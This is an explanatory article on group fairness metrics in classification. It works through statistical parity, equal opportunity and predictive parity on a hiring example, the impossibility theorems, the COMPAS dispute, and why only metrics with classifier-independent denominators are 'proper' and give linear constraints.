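# Statistical parity, equal opportunity and calibration as group fairness metrics: which are proper and why that matters for optimisation

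## Classifiers, groups and the table of outcomes

Group fairness metrics compare the decisions of a classifier, a rule that sorts people into yes and no, across groups such as men and women. Statistical parity, equal opportunity and calibration are three of the best known, and each compares a fraction for one group with the same fraction for the other. In statistical parity and equal opportunity, the denominator is a count of people that the data fix before training begins. Calibration, in the form that measures what fraction of the selected people were good choices, has the number of people selected as its denominator. That number changes with the classifier, which makes the metric much harder to optimise.

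An employer sifting job applications knows some features of each applicant, written X, such as years of experience and a test score. The employer wants to know the true label Y, which is 1 if the applicant is qualified and 0 if not. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) uses the similar example of a bank, which has to decide on a loan before anyone knows whether the borrower will repay. In both cases a model has to estimate Y from X, usually by computing a score between 0 and 1 that is higher for people more likely to have Y = 1. The prediction Ŷ is then 1 (hire, lend, admit) if the score is above a cut-off and 0 if it is below.

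A denotes the group and here takes the values 0 and 1. It may or may not be among the features. Leaving it out has a limited effect, because many harmless-looking features each carry a little information about it. The textbook chapter *Classification* uses browsing history as an example. A visit to any one site is very weak evidence of a person's gender, but a model can predict gender quite well from visits to enough sites.

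Statisticians represent the population as a probability distribution, in which every combination of X, A and Y has a fixed weight. Treating the weights as fixed assumes that the prediction cannot affect the outcome, but *Classification* points out that in practice a school that expects a student to drop out may step in and make dropping out less likely.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call a fairness criterion oblivious if it depends only on the joint distribution of (Ŷ, A, Y), that is, on how often each combination of prediction, group and true label occurs. If each variable has two values, there are eight combinations, and their frequencies determine whether the criterion holds. An auditor can therefore check it without seeing the features or the inside of the model. Hardt and colleagues also prove that two situations with quite different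 causes, and perhaps different intuitive verdicts on what is fair, can produce the same eight frequencies, in which case no oblivious criterion can distinguish them.

### Two groups of applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply from each group. Of these, 500 are qualified in group 0 and 200 in group 1. The classifier selects 400 people in group 0, of whom 320 are qualified, and 250 in group 1, of whom 150 are qualified. The other counts in the table follow by subtraction.

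| Group 0 | Selected (Ŷ=1) | Rejected (Ŷ=0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified (Y=1) | 320 | 180 | 500 |
| Unqualified (Y=0) | 80 | 420 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

| Group 1 | Selected (Ŷ=1) | Rejected (Ŷ=0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified (Y=1) | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Unqualified (Y=0) | 100 | 700 | 800 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

In *FACT*, Kim, Chen and Talwalkar (2020) stack two such tables into a single object with eight cells and treat the group sizes and the numbers of qualified people as known constants. These constants fix the row totals but not the column totals. In group 0, the 320 and the 180 must add up to 500 under any classifier, because each of the 500 qualified applicants is either selected or rejected. For a given dataset, therefore, only four of the eight numbers are free: how many qualified and how many unqualified people the classifier selects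 in each group.

These tables give four rates for each group. The base rate, P(Y=1 | A=a), is the share of the group that is qualified, and it does not depend on the classifier. The selection rate, P(Ŷ=1 | A=a), is the share of the group that the classifier selects. The true positive rate, P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=a), is the share of the group's qualified people whom the classifier selects. The positive predictive value, P(Y=1 | Ŷ=1, A=a), is the share of the group's selected people who are qualified.

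A conditional probability is one joint probability divided by another. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2023) write the last three rates in this form in *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning*, a paper on training one model across many devices without sharing their data. The base rate can be written the same way.

| Rate | Top | Bottom | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | P(Y=1, A=a) | P(A=a) | 500/1,000 = 0.50 | 200/1,000 = 0.20 |
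| Selection rate | P(Ŷ=1, A=a) | P(A=a) | 400/1,000 = 0.40 | 250/1,000 = 0.25 |
| True positive rate | P(Ŷ=1, Y=1, A=a) | P(Y=1, A=a) | 320/500 = 0.64 | 150/200 = 0.75 |
| Positive predictive value | P(Ŷ=1, Y=1, A=a) | P(Ŷ=1, A=a) | 320/400 = 0.80 | 150/250 = 0.60 |

The table shows headcounts. Dividing a rate's numerator and denominator by the 2,000 applicants turns both into probabilities without changing the rate. For example, the true positive rate in group 0 can be written as 0.16/0.25.

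Which group comes off better depends on the rate. An applicant from group 0 is more likely to get the job, but a qualified applicant from group 1 is more likely to get it than a qualified one from group 0. Among the people hired, those from group 0 are more often qualified. This kind of conflict also arises without specially chosen numbers. The course text *Group Fairness Metrics* trains an ordinary logistic regression on synthetic hiring data and finds selection rates of about 15% for women, 23% for men and 11% for non-binary applicants, while the positive predictive values are close, at 77%, 81% and 82%. The fairness metrics differ in which rate they require to be equal across groups, so whether this model counts as fair depends on the metric.

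Suppose the employer raises the cut-off for group 0, so that the model selects 300 people there instead of 400, and 270 of them are qualified. The selection rate falls from 400/1,000 to 300/1,000 and the true positive rate from 320/500 to 270/500. Only the numerators change, because the group still has 1,000 applicants, 500 of them qualified. The positive predictive value rises from 320/400 to 270/300, and its denominator changes too, because it counts the people the classifier selected. Wilms and Heitz sort rates by what they condition on besides the group: nothing, as in the selection rate; the outcome Y, as in the true positive rate; or the decision, as in the positive predictive value. Changing the classifier can change the denominator only in the third kind, because the data fix the denominators of the first two.

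### Choosing at random

So far the classifier has given each applicant a definite yes or no, but the mathematics is much easier if it can also select applicants with some probability. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) defines a randomised classifier as a function f(x, a) with values between 0 and 1, where f(x, a) is the probability of selecting a person with features x in group a. An ordinary classifier is the special case in which f is always 0 or 1. With a randomised classifier, we replace the number of people selected in a group with the expected number, which is the sum of f over the group's members.

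Another way to get a randomised classifier is to keep several ordinary ones and draw one at random for each decision. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) do this in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, on the grounds that mixtures can reach better combinations of accuracy and fairness than any single classifier in the set. They also show that the mixture's error rate is the average of the separate error rates, weighted by how often each classifier is drawn, and the same is true of selection rates and true positive rates. If the example classifier is mixed half and half with one that selects everybody, the mixture selects 700 people in group 0 on average, 410 of them qualified. The selection rate is then 0.70, halfway between 0.40 and 1, and the true positive rate is 0.82, halfway between 0.64 and 1. The positive predictive value is not an average of this kind. It is 410/700,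 or about 0.59, whereas the halfway point between 0.80 and 0.50 is 0.65.

A drawback of randomising is that two identical applicants can get different answers. Some of the fair classifiers in Fairlearn, a Python library for fairness in machine learning, nonetheless make randomised predictions, so running one twice on the same data may give different outputs.

### Losses, constraints, penalties and gradients

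Training searches for the classifier that does best on some measure, normally a loss, which is a number for how bad it is to predict ŷ when the truth is y. The simplest loss is 1 for each mistake and 0 for each correct answer. The example classifier makes 260 mistakes in group 0 (80 unqualified people selected, 180 qualified people rejected) and 150 in group 1, so its average loss is 410/2,000, an error rate of 20.5%.

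If a person with given features and group is qualified with probability η, selecting them is a mistake with probability 1 − η and rejecting them is a mistake with probability η. A classifier that selects them with probability f therefore makes a mistake with probability f(1 − η) + (1 − f)η, which equals η + f(1 − 2η). Zeng and colleagues use this to write the error rate of any randomised classifier as a weighted sum of its outputs f, with weights 1 − 2η, plus a constant that does not depend on the classifier. The weight is negative exactly when η is above one half, so with no fairness requirement the most accurate rule selects everyone who is more likely than not to be qualified.

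Losses can also apply to scores. The squared loss, (y − s)², is 0.04 when a qualified applicant gets a score of 0.8 and 0.64 when an unqualified applicant gets the same score.

Training can include a fairness requirement as a constraint, a condition that a classifier must meet to be admissible. An employer might demand the lowest error rate among classifiers whose selection rates differ by at most 0.05 between groups. This would exclude the example classifier, which has a gap of 0.15, however accurate it is. Tools may define the limit differently. In Fairlearn's *Reductions*, it applies to the distance between each group's rate and the overall rate. The overall selection rate in the example is 650/2,000, or 0.325, and each group's rate is 0.075 from it, so a limit of 0.1 would admit the classifier despite its gap of 0.15.

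The alternative is to add a penalty term, which rules out no classifier. Training then minimises the loss plus a coefficient λ times the gap. Suppose a second classifier has an error rate of 0.225 and a gap of 0.05. With λ = 0.1, the first classifier scores 0.205 + 0.015 = 0.220 and the second 0.225 + 0.005 = 0.230, so training selects the first. With λ = 0.5, the totals are 0.280 and 0.250, so it selects the second. The coefficient determines how heavily the gap is penalised, and the size of the gap depends on which classifier then has the lowest total.

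Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that adding a weighted penalty to the objective is the wrong default when a requirement is not negotiable. Finding the coefficient that produces the wanted level often takes trial and error. In one of their experiments, on making a neural network sparse, it took seven full training runs, where a constrained method needs one. Sometimes no coefficient works. Their example is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some level ε between 0 and 1. The solution is the point where sin x equals ε. But if c·sin x is added to the objective, the minimum is at π/2 for every c below 1, which breaks the constraint, and at 0 for every c above 1, which makes sin x lower than required. This happens because the problem is not convex. When the objective and constraint are convex (roughly bowl-shaped, with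 no separate dips), the right coefficient does in general exist, though one still has to find it. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, point out that a constraint such as 80% recall (another name for the true positive rate) in India means the same thing whether it stands alone or beside a hundred others, whereas penalty weights can interact unexpectedly.

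Most models today learn by gradient descent. A model has adjustable parameters, often millions, and the gradient is a list of slopes, each measuring how fast the loss would rise if one parameter increased slightly. Training repeatedly computes these slopes and moves every parameter a small step against its slope.

Gradient-based training has trouble with headcounts. If the cut-off is 0.5 and an applicant's score rises from 0.61 to 0.62, the number of people selected does not change, so the slope is zero. When a score crosses the cut-off, the count jumps by one and has no slope at all. Neither case shows how to adjust the model. The usual remedy is to replace the count with a smooth function. Wang and colleagues add up the scores of a group's members instead of counting how many exceed 0.5. This sum is also the expected number selected by a randomised classifier that uses each score as the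 probability of selection. The sum can differ greatly from the count. If ten people all have a score of 0.6, the cut-off selects all ten, but their scores add up to six. Cotter and colleagues warn that a model trained on smoothed constraints may therefore miss the original ones, or satisfy them by a wider margin than required.

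## Statistical parity, equal opportunity and two meanings of calibration

Statistical parity, equal opportunity and predictive parity each compare one of the rates in the tables above between the two groups. Wang and colleagues write all three as absolute differences, so a gap of 0 means that the groups are level. For the example classifier the gaps are:

- Statistical parity: |P(Ŷ=1 | A=0) − P(Ŷ=1 | A=1)| = |0.40 − 0.25| = 0.15
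- Equal opportunity: |P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=0) − P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=1)| = |0.64 − 0.75| = 0.11
- Predictive parity: |P(Y=1 | Ŷ=1, A=0) − P(Y=1 | Ŷ=1, A=1)| = |0.80 − 0.60| = 0.20

Taking the absolute value hides which group has the higher rate, because the gaps would be the same if the two groups swapped rates. Some definitions divide the rates instead of subtracting them. Hardt and colleagues mention one based on the "80% rule" in the legal literature. The example classifier would fail that rule, since group 1's selection rate is 62.5% of group 0's.

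Statistical parity, now often called demographic parity, requires the people who receive a positive decision to have the same demographics as the whole population. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) defined it this way, though several machine learning papers had already used the idea. In the example, group 1 makes up half of the applicants but only 250 of the 650 people selected, or 38%. Requiring group 1's share to be the same among applicants and among those selected is equivalent to requiring equal selection rates. Dwork and colleagues argued that statistical parity is not enough, because a classifier can satisfy it and still be blatantly unfair to individuals. The lecture notes *Fairness in Machine Learning* (de Raaij, 2026) give a small case with two groups of four people, each with two qualified members. The classifier is right about everyone in one group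 and wrong about everyone in the other, but it satisfies statistical parity because it selects half of each group.

A second objection, which Hardt and colleagues credit to Dwork and colleagues, is that statistical parity can make a classifier much less useful, and can even rule out a perfect one. If the employer selected exactly the qualified applicants, the selection rates would be 0.50 and 0.20. The gap would be 0.30, twice that of the flawed classifier in the example. Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity as an alternative. It compares only qualified people, so a perfect classifier always satisfies it. They introduced it as a weaker form of equalized odds, which also requires equal false positive rates. A group's false positive rate is the share of its unqualified people whom the classifier selects. In the example these rates are 80/500 = 0.16 and 100/800 = 0.125.

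Predictive parity, which compares groups among the people the classifier has selected, got its name from Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a paper on tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The general idea of comparing groups this way is much older. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, point out that researchers on educational and employment tests had already proposed several definitions of fairness in the 1960s and 1970s and shown that they could not all hold at once.

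### Calibrated scores and calibrated decisions

Wang and colleagues call predictive parity "well-calibration". This is confusing, because calibration usually describes scores, and a classifier can have calibrated scores without having predictive parity.

A score is calibrated if it can be read as a probability, so that 70% of people with a score of 0.7 are qualified. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019) note in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* that this measures how good a prediction is and has nothing to do with groups. Calibration becomes a fairness criterion when it has to hold in each group separately, so that P(Y=1 | S=s, A=a) = s for every score s and both groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) call this calibration within groups in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They argue that without it, a decision-maker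 has a reason to treat two people with the same score differently depending on their group.

Sufficiency is a weaker condition, requiring only that people with the same score be equally likely to be qualified in both groups: P(Y=1 | S=s, A=0) = P(Y=1 | S=s, A=1). Equivalently, Y is independent of A given the score. The score need not be a probability. On a scale from 1 to 10, a 7 might correspond to a 55% chance of being qualified, as long as it does so in both groups. Matsui Smola and Smola write f(s) for the chance that both groups share at score s, so calibration within groups is the special case f(s) = s.

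The names vary between authors. Chouldechova calls a score that satisfies sufficiency "well-calibrated". Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, calls such a score "calibrated" and keeps "well-calibrated" for the stronger condition. Wang and colleagues describe a well-calibrated model as one that in effect satisfies sufficiency, but their metric covers only the selected people.

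The yes/no decision can also serve as the score. Because it has only two values, sufficiency then requires the groups to have the same share of qualified people among those selected and the same share among those rejected. Baer and colleagues use the name predictive parity for both conditions together, while Chouldechova uses it for the first alone, which is the meaning used here. The choice can matter, since in the example the groups differ more among rejected applicants than among selected ones. Of those rejected, 180 of 600 (30%) are qualified in group 0 and 50 of 750 (about 7%) in group 1.

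Applying a cut-off to scores that are calibrated within groups can produce decisions without predictive parity. Here is a case with 100 people in each group and three possible scores:

| Score | Group 0, people | Group 0, qualified | Group 1, people | Group 1, qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 36 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 12 | 50 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 4 | 40 | 4 |

Every score is exactly right in both groups. With a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier selects 60 people from each. In group 0, 48 of them are qualified, and in group 1, 39 are, so the positive predictive values are 0.80 and 0.65. When scores are calibrated within groups, the positive predictive value is the average score of the people above the cut-off. It is higher in group 0 because most of the people selected there have a score of 0.9, while most of those selected in group 1 have a score of 0.6. Chouldechova gives the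 general explanation that score distributions can differ between groups even when the scores are calibrated.

Raising the cut-off to 0.7 leaves only people with a score of 0.9, and the positive predictive value becomes 0.90 in both groups. Predictive parity therefore depends on both the cut-off and the scores. It can also hold when the scores are not calibrated. If the model gave 0.99 to everyone who now gets 0.9, the decisions at a cut-off of 0.7 would not change and predictive parity would still hold, but those scores would be too high.

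### How the three rates depend on each other

The selection rate, the true positive rate and the positive predictive value are connected through the people who are both selected and qualified. Their share of a group can be worked out in two ways. One is to start from the qualified people and take the fraction selected, which gives base rate × true positive rate. The other is to start from the selected people and take the fraction qualified, which gives selection rate × positive predictive value. Setting the two equal and dividing by the selection rate gives

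positive predictive value = true positive rate × base rate / selection rate.

In group 0 this is 0.64 × 0.50 / 0.40 = 0.80, and in group 1 it is 0.75 × 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.60, as in the table of rates.

If statistical parity and equal opportunity both hold, the groups have the same selection rate and the same true positive rate, so only the base rate in the formula differs. The ratio of the groups' positive predictive values therefore equals the ratio of their base rates, which in the example is 0.50/0.20 = 2.5. Since the positive predictive value in group 0 cannot exceed 1, the value in group 1 cannot exceed 0.4. At least 60% of the people the employer selects from group 1 will be unqualified, however good the features and the model are.

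The same reasoning applies to the other two pairs of metrics. In each row below, a classifier for the original 1,000 applicants per group satisfies two metrics exactly, and the identity determines the ratio between the groups' values on the third.

| Metrics that hold | Group 0: selected (qualified) | Group 1: selected (qualified) | Remaining rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity, equal opportunity | 400 (300) | 400 (120) | Positive predictive value: 0.75 and 0.30 |
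| Equal opportunity, predictive parity | 400 (300) | 160 (120) | Selection rate: 0.40 and 0.16 |
| Statistical parity, predictive parity | 200 (150) | 200 (150) | True positive rate: 0.30 and 0.75 |

So any two of these metrics can hold when base rates differ. All three can hold together only if the base rates are equal, or in the useless case where the classifier selects no qualified people. Even a perfect classifier fails statistical parity when base rates differ, because its selection rates equal the base rates.

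### The impossibility theorems

The best-known impossibility results concern stronger conditions than these, and each has its own exceptions. Kleinberg and colleagues require scores to be calibrated within each group and to satisfy two "balance" conditions: qualified people must have the same average score in both groups, and so must unqualified people. They prove that all three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction, meaning that each combination of features belongs only to qualified people or only to unqualified ones.

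The core of the proof is short enough to run on the example. Let x be the average score of unqualified people and y that of qualified people. By the balance conditions, x and y are the same in both groups. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to the number of qualified people in it. With 500 qualified and 500 unqualified people in group 0, and 200 and 800 in group 1, this means

500x + 500y = 500 and 800x + 200y = 200.

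The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every unqualified person has a score of 0 and every qualified person a score of 1. If both groups had 500 qualified people, the two equations would be identical, with many solutions. One is to give everybody a score of 0.5, which meets all three conditions but is useless. Equal base rates make the conditions compatible, but a particular score may still violate them.

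Kleinberg and colleagues also show that relaxing the three conditions slightly does not help much. If all three hold approximately, then either the base rates must be approximately equal or prediction must be approximately perfect. As the error in the conditions shrinks to zero, so does the permitted departure from equal base rates or perfect prediction. The proof does not depend on how the scores were produced, so the result applies to human judges as well as software.

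Chouldechova's theorem is about decisions at a given cut-off. Among the people selected in a group, the ratio of qualified to unqualified is the base rate times the true positive rate, divided by the share of unqualified people in the group times the false positive rate. Writing p for the base rate, PPV for the positive predictive value, and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, this is

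PPV / (1 − PPV) = p / (1 − p) × TPR / FPR,

a rearrangement of the equation in the paper. For group 0 it reads 4 = 1 × 0.64/0.16, and for group 1 it reads 1.5 = 0.25 × 0.75/0.125. If the two groups have the same true and false positive rates but different base rates, the right-hand sides differ, and so must the positive predictive values. Predictive parity is therefore incompatible with equal error rates whenever base rates differ.

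The equation does not rule out every imperfect classifier, because it breaks down when the false positive rate is zero. A classifier that selects half of the qualified people in each group and nobody else has a true positive rate of 0.5, a false positive rate of 0 and a positive predictive value of 1 in both groups. The equation also fails to rule out a classifier that selects only unqualified people, which has a positive predictive value of 0. This gap in the equation closes if the groups must also have the same share of qualified people among the rejected. In the example, the first classifier would leave 250 qualified people among 750 rejected in group 0, and 100 among 900 in group 1. Baer and colleagues state the theorem for this stricter requirement, with a perfect classifier as the exception.

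Matsui Smola and Smola set out what happens when each notion applies to the whole range of scores instead of to one rate at one cut-off. Statistical parity becomes independence, which means that the score has the same distribution in both groups. Equalized odds becomes separation: the distribution is the same among qualified people, and the same among unqualified people. The third notion is sufficiency. When base rates differ, each pair fails in its own way:

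- A score with independence and separation carries no information about who is qualified.
- A score with separation and sufficiency must identify the qualified people without error.
- No score at all has independence and sufficiency, because sufficiency forces the average of f(S) in each group to equal its base rate, and independence forces the two averages to be the same.

These results contrast with the table above, in which every pair of single-rate metrics was achievable. Much of the apparent conflict between papers on this subject comes from switching between the two kinds of condition. The blog post *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* gives an example that looks impossible. One group has 40 positives and 10 negatives, and the other has 10 positives and 40 negatives. A classifier selects all the positives and 20% of the negatives in each group, so the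 error rates are equal. The positive predictive values are 40/42 and 10/18. If the model gives each selected person their group's value as a score, and gives everyone else 0, the scores are calibrated within groups.

Neither theorem is violated, because the decisions have equal error rates but not predictive parity, and the scores are calibrated but not balanced. Positives average about 0.95 in one group and 0.56 in the other. According to the post, such cases are unlikely in practice. Each group traces out a curve of true positive rates against false positive rates as the cut-off varies, and the two curves have to meet at the chosen point.

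If everyone faces the same cut-off, it can be impossible to satisfy even one metric. Camp proves this for scores that meet two requirements. First, the chance of being qualified must rise with the score and be the same in both groups at each score. Second, the ratio between the two groups' score distributions must never fall as the score rises, so that higher scores are relatively more common in one of the groups. Then, at any cut-off that selects some people but not everyone, the group with the higher base rate has higher selection, true positive and false positive rates, and its positive predictive value is at least as high as the other group's.

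An example from de Raaij fits this pattern. A bank knows each applicant's exact chance of repaying and lends to everyone whose chance is at least 75%. The chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in one group and between 0.5 and 1 in the other. Among people who would have repaid, the bank turns away 56% in the first group and 42% in the second, so equal opportunity fails. The selection rates are 0.25 and 0.50, so statistical parity fails too. Predictive parity happens to hold, because above the cut-off both groups are spread evenly between 0.75 and 1, with an average of 0.875. In the hiring classifier, by contrast, group 0 has the higher base rate but the lower true positive rate. By Camp's result, the employer cannot have obtained that classifier by applying one cut-off to scores of this kind.

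### The COMPAS dispute

These theorems appeared during an argument about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, which used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica checked who was arrested again within two years, and treated scores of 5 and above as a prediction of reoffending. The following rates are calculated from the counts in its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Y = 1 for people who reoffended, and "selected" means labelled higher risk.

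| Rate | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1,901/3,696 = 0.51 | 966/2,454 = 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Selection rate | 2,174/3,696 = 0.59 | 854/2,454 = 0.35 | 0.24 |
| True positive rate | 1,369/1,901 = 0.72 | 505/966 = 0.52 | 0.20 |
| False positive rate | 805/1,795 = 0.45 | 349/1,488 = 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Positive predictive value | 1,369/2,174 = 0.63 | 505/854 = 0.59 | 0.04 |

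ProPublica concentrated on the tool's errors. Among people who did not reoffend, it had labelled 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants higher risk. Among people who did reoffend, it had labelled 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants low risk. Hardt and colleagues had in mind a desirable positive outcome, such as repaying a loan. Here a positive label means higher risk, so equal opportunity in their sense applies to people who did not reoffend, and the relevant gap is in the false positive rate.

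Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova reports that other critics of the analysis defended the tool by saying its scores were calibrated. Later accounts often treat the two replies as one. Matsui Smola and Smola, for example, describe Northpointe's own defence as one about calibration. Chouldechova found that both claims held approximately on the Broward data, though predictive parity held only when the cut-off for high risk was a score above 4 or stricter. The error rates differed between groups across the whole range of cut-offs.

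Both sides had therefore described the tool correctly. When base rates are 51% and 39% and the tool makes false positives, predictive parity rules out equal error rates. This does not determine how large the imbalance must be or which error rate it must appear in, but Camp's work gives a partial answer. The COMPAS scores approximately meet its two requirements, which implies that the false negative rate for white defendants is at least 1.31 times that for black defendants, the false positive rate for black defendants is at least 1.25 times that for white defendants, or both. The actual ratios are 1.7 and 1.9, both well above these minimums. In Baer and colleagues' view, the theorems turned a statistical disagreement into a philosophical one about which of the metrics a court should care about.

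According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in constructing the dataset raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. But it does change the positive predictive value, which depends on the base rate. ProPublica's figure across all defendants was 0.61. With the same error rates and a base rate of 36.2%, the equation above gives about 0.52.

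## What makes a metric proper, and which metrics are

Changing the classifier changes the denominators in predictive parity but not those in statistical parity or equal opportunity. Wang and colleagues turned this difference into a definition. They start from what they call group-based metrics, which have the form

F(f, D) = |a(f, D)/b(f, D) − c(f, D)/d(f, D)|.

Here f is the classifier and D is the distribution of the data. The expectations a and b count only members of group 0, and the expectations c and d count only members of group 1. All four expectations and the two ratios lie between 0 and 1. A group-based metric is proper if b and d depend only on D, so that changing the classifier does not change them. Wang and colleagues gave both definitions in a 2023 preprint, which was published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024.

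In the hiring example the four quantities have the following values, each of them a number of people divided by all 2,000 applicants.

| Metric | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | P(Ŷ=1, A=0) = 0.20 | P(A=0) = 0.50 | P(Ŷ=1, A=1) = 0.125 | P(A=1) = 0.50 |
| Equal opportunity | P(Ŷ=1, Y=1, A=0) = 0.16 | P(Y=1, A=0) = 0.25 | P(Ŷ=1, Y=1, A=1) = 0.075 | P(Y=1, A=1) = 0.10 |
| Predictive parity | P(Ŷ=1, Y=1, A=0) = 0.16 | P(Ŷ=1, A=0) = 0.20 | P(Ŷ=1, Y=1, A=1) = 0.075 | P(Ŷ=1, A=1) = 0.125 |

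Statistical parity and equal opportunity are proper because the prediction Ŷ does not appear in b or d. Predictive parity is not proper, because Ŷ appears in both. Equal opportunity and predictive parity have the same numerator, the number of people who are both qualified and selected. They differ only in the denominator, which is the number qualified for equal opportunity and the number selected for predictive parity.

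Without the word "expectation", the definition would not exclude anything. If a could be any function of the classifier and the data, one could set a to the positive predictive value of group 0 and b to 1, and do the same for group 1. The denominators would then be constant, and predictive parity would count as proper.

Requiring expectations rules this out because expectations are linear in the data distribution, a fact that Wang and colleagues use in their proofs. If two populations of equal size merge, an expectation in the merged population is the average of its values in the two. Positive predictive value lacks this property. Suppose a second employer also has 1,000 applicants from group 0, and the classifier selects 100 of them, of whom 20 are qualified. The positive predictive value is 320/400, or 0.80, at the first employer and 20/100, or 0.20, at the second. For both together it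 is 340/500, or 0.68, while the average is 0.50. Positive predictive value therefore cannot serve as *a* and has to enter the formula as a ratio of two expectations, whose denominator depends on the classifier.

### Oblivious metrics and proper scoring rules

All three metrics are oblivious in the sense of Hardt and colleagues, because an auditor can compute every number in the table above for an existing classifier from the joint distribution of (Ŷ, A, Y) alone. Properness depends instead on which parts of a metric's formula change when the classifier does, and a metric can have either property without the other.

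Predictive parity is oblivious but not proper. If the employer compares selection rates only among applicants with a university degree, the metric is proper but not oblivious. Its denominator is the number of degree-holders in each group, which is fixed by the data, but the eight counts of predictions, groups and labels don't include who has a degree. Comparing positive predictive values among degree-holders would be neither proper nor oblivious.

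"Proper" also has an unrelated meaning in statistics. A proper scoring rule is a loss for probability forecasts whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probability. Squared loss is proper in this sense. For an applicant with a 70% chance of being qualified, the expected squared loss is 0.21 for a score of 0.7, 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.30 for 1. Absolute loss, |y − s|, is not proper in this sense. Its expected value for the same applicant is 0.42 for a score of 0.7 but 0.30 for a score of 1, so a forecaster does better by exaggerating.

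Scoring rules involve no groups or denominators. Using "proper" for both scoring rules and fairness metrics is still unfortunate, because minimising a proper scoring rule is a standard way to obtain calibrated scores, while Wang and colleagues call the fairness metric that is not proper "well-calibration".

### From fixed denominators to linear constraints

Properness restricts only the denominators. For a limit on the metric to be a linear constraint, which is convenient for optimisation, the numerators must also be linear in f. Each must be a weighted sum of the classifier's outputs, possibly plus a constant, with weights that do not depend on the classifier. Dividing by fixed b and d only rescales these terms, so the signed gap c/d − a/b is also linear in f. A limit of 0.05 on the absolute gap then becomes two linear inequalities, which require the signed gap to be at most 0.05 and at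 least −0.05. For statistical parity in the example, the numbers of people selected from the two groups may differ by at most 50.

The converse also holds for a given dataset. We can split any weighted sum of outputs into one part per group and write each part over a fixed denominator. So, ignoring the requirement that everything lie between 0 and 1, the proper metrics with numerators linear in f are the same as the metrics whose limits are linear constraints.

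Zeng and colleagues define a linear disparity measure as a weighted sum of this kind, averaged over the population, and derive the weights. For statistical parity, each person's weight is 1/P(A=1) in group 1 and −1/P(A=0) in group 0. In the example, the weights are 2 and −2, so the average is (250 × 2 − 400 × 2)/2,000 = −0.15. This is the usual gap between the two groups' rates, and it is negative because group 1 has the lower rate.

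For equal opportunity, the weight is η/P(Y=1, A=a), with a minus sign in group 0, where η is the person's probability of being qualified. An applicant with η = 0.6 has a weight of 6 in group 1 and −2.4 in group 0. The weight is larger in group 1 because that group has fewer qualified people, so selecting one more of them changes the group's true positive rate more. These weights depend on the data but not on f. For predictive parity, the corresponding weight would be η/P(Ŷ=1, A=a), which changes whenever the number of people selected changes.

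Most numerators in this field are linear because decisions are binary. If f is either 0 or 1 for each person, any quantity that depends on the decision has just two possible values per person, and a straight line passes through any two points. Even f² is linear, because it equals f. The numerators stay linear for randomised classifiers, which average over yes/no decisions.

A metric on scores can be proper without being linear. One example compares the mean squared error of the scores in the two groups. Its denominators are P(A=0) and P(A=1), so it is proper. But the squared loss for a qualified applicant is 1 at a score of 0, 0 at a score of 1, and 0.25 at a score of 0.5, where a linear function would give 0.5. The selection rate is linear in the decisions but not in the scores, because the count jumps when a score crosses the cut-off. A metric that is linear in a model's outputs may also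 not be linear in its parameters, since a neural network's outputs are nonlinear functions of its parameters.

### The same line under other names

Several papers made almost the same distinction before anyone called these metrics proper. Agarwal and colleagues build constraints from conditional averages. The quantity they average may depend on the classifier's decision, but the event they condition on may depend only on the features, the group and the true label. A conditional average is an expectation divided by the probability of the event, so under this restriction the denominator is the same for every classifier. Like Wang and colleagues, they exclude calibration and predictive parity because the event would have to include the classifier's output.

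*Classification with Fairness Constraints* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2018) puts both kinds of metric into one family. It starts from the probability that a person is selected, given their group and some event that does not depend on the classifier. A linear rate is a weighted sum of such probabilities, plus a constant if needed, and a linear-fractional rate is one such sum divided by another. Of the eleven rates the paper lists, seven are linear. The other four are the positive and negative predictive values and the false discovery and false omission rates, which all condition on the decision. The paper gives an algorithm that also handles these four.

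Kim and colleagues instead ask what a fairness condition looks like in terms of the eight counts. Let TP be the number of qualified people selected in a group and FP the number of unqualified people selected. Setting the positive predictive values equal and multiplying out the denominators gives

TP₁ × FP₀ = TP₀ × FP₁.

In the example, the left side is 150 × 80 = 12,000 and the right side is 320 × 100 = 32,000. All four factors depend on the classifier, so the condition is quadratic. Statistical parity also gives products when multiplied out, here 1,000 × 250 and 1,000 × 400, but one factor in each is a fixed group size, so that condition is linear.

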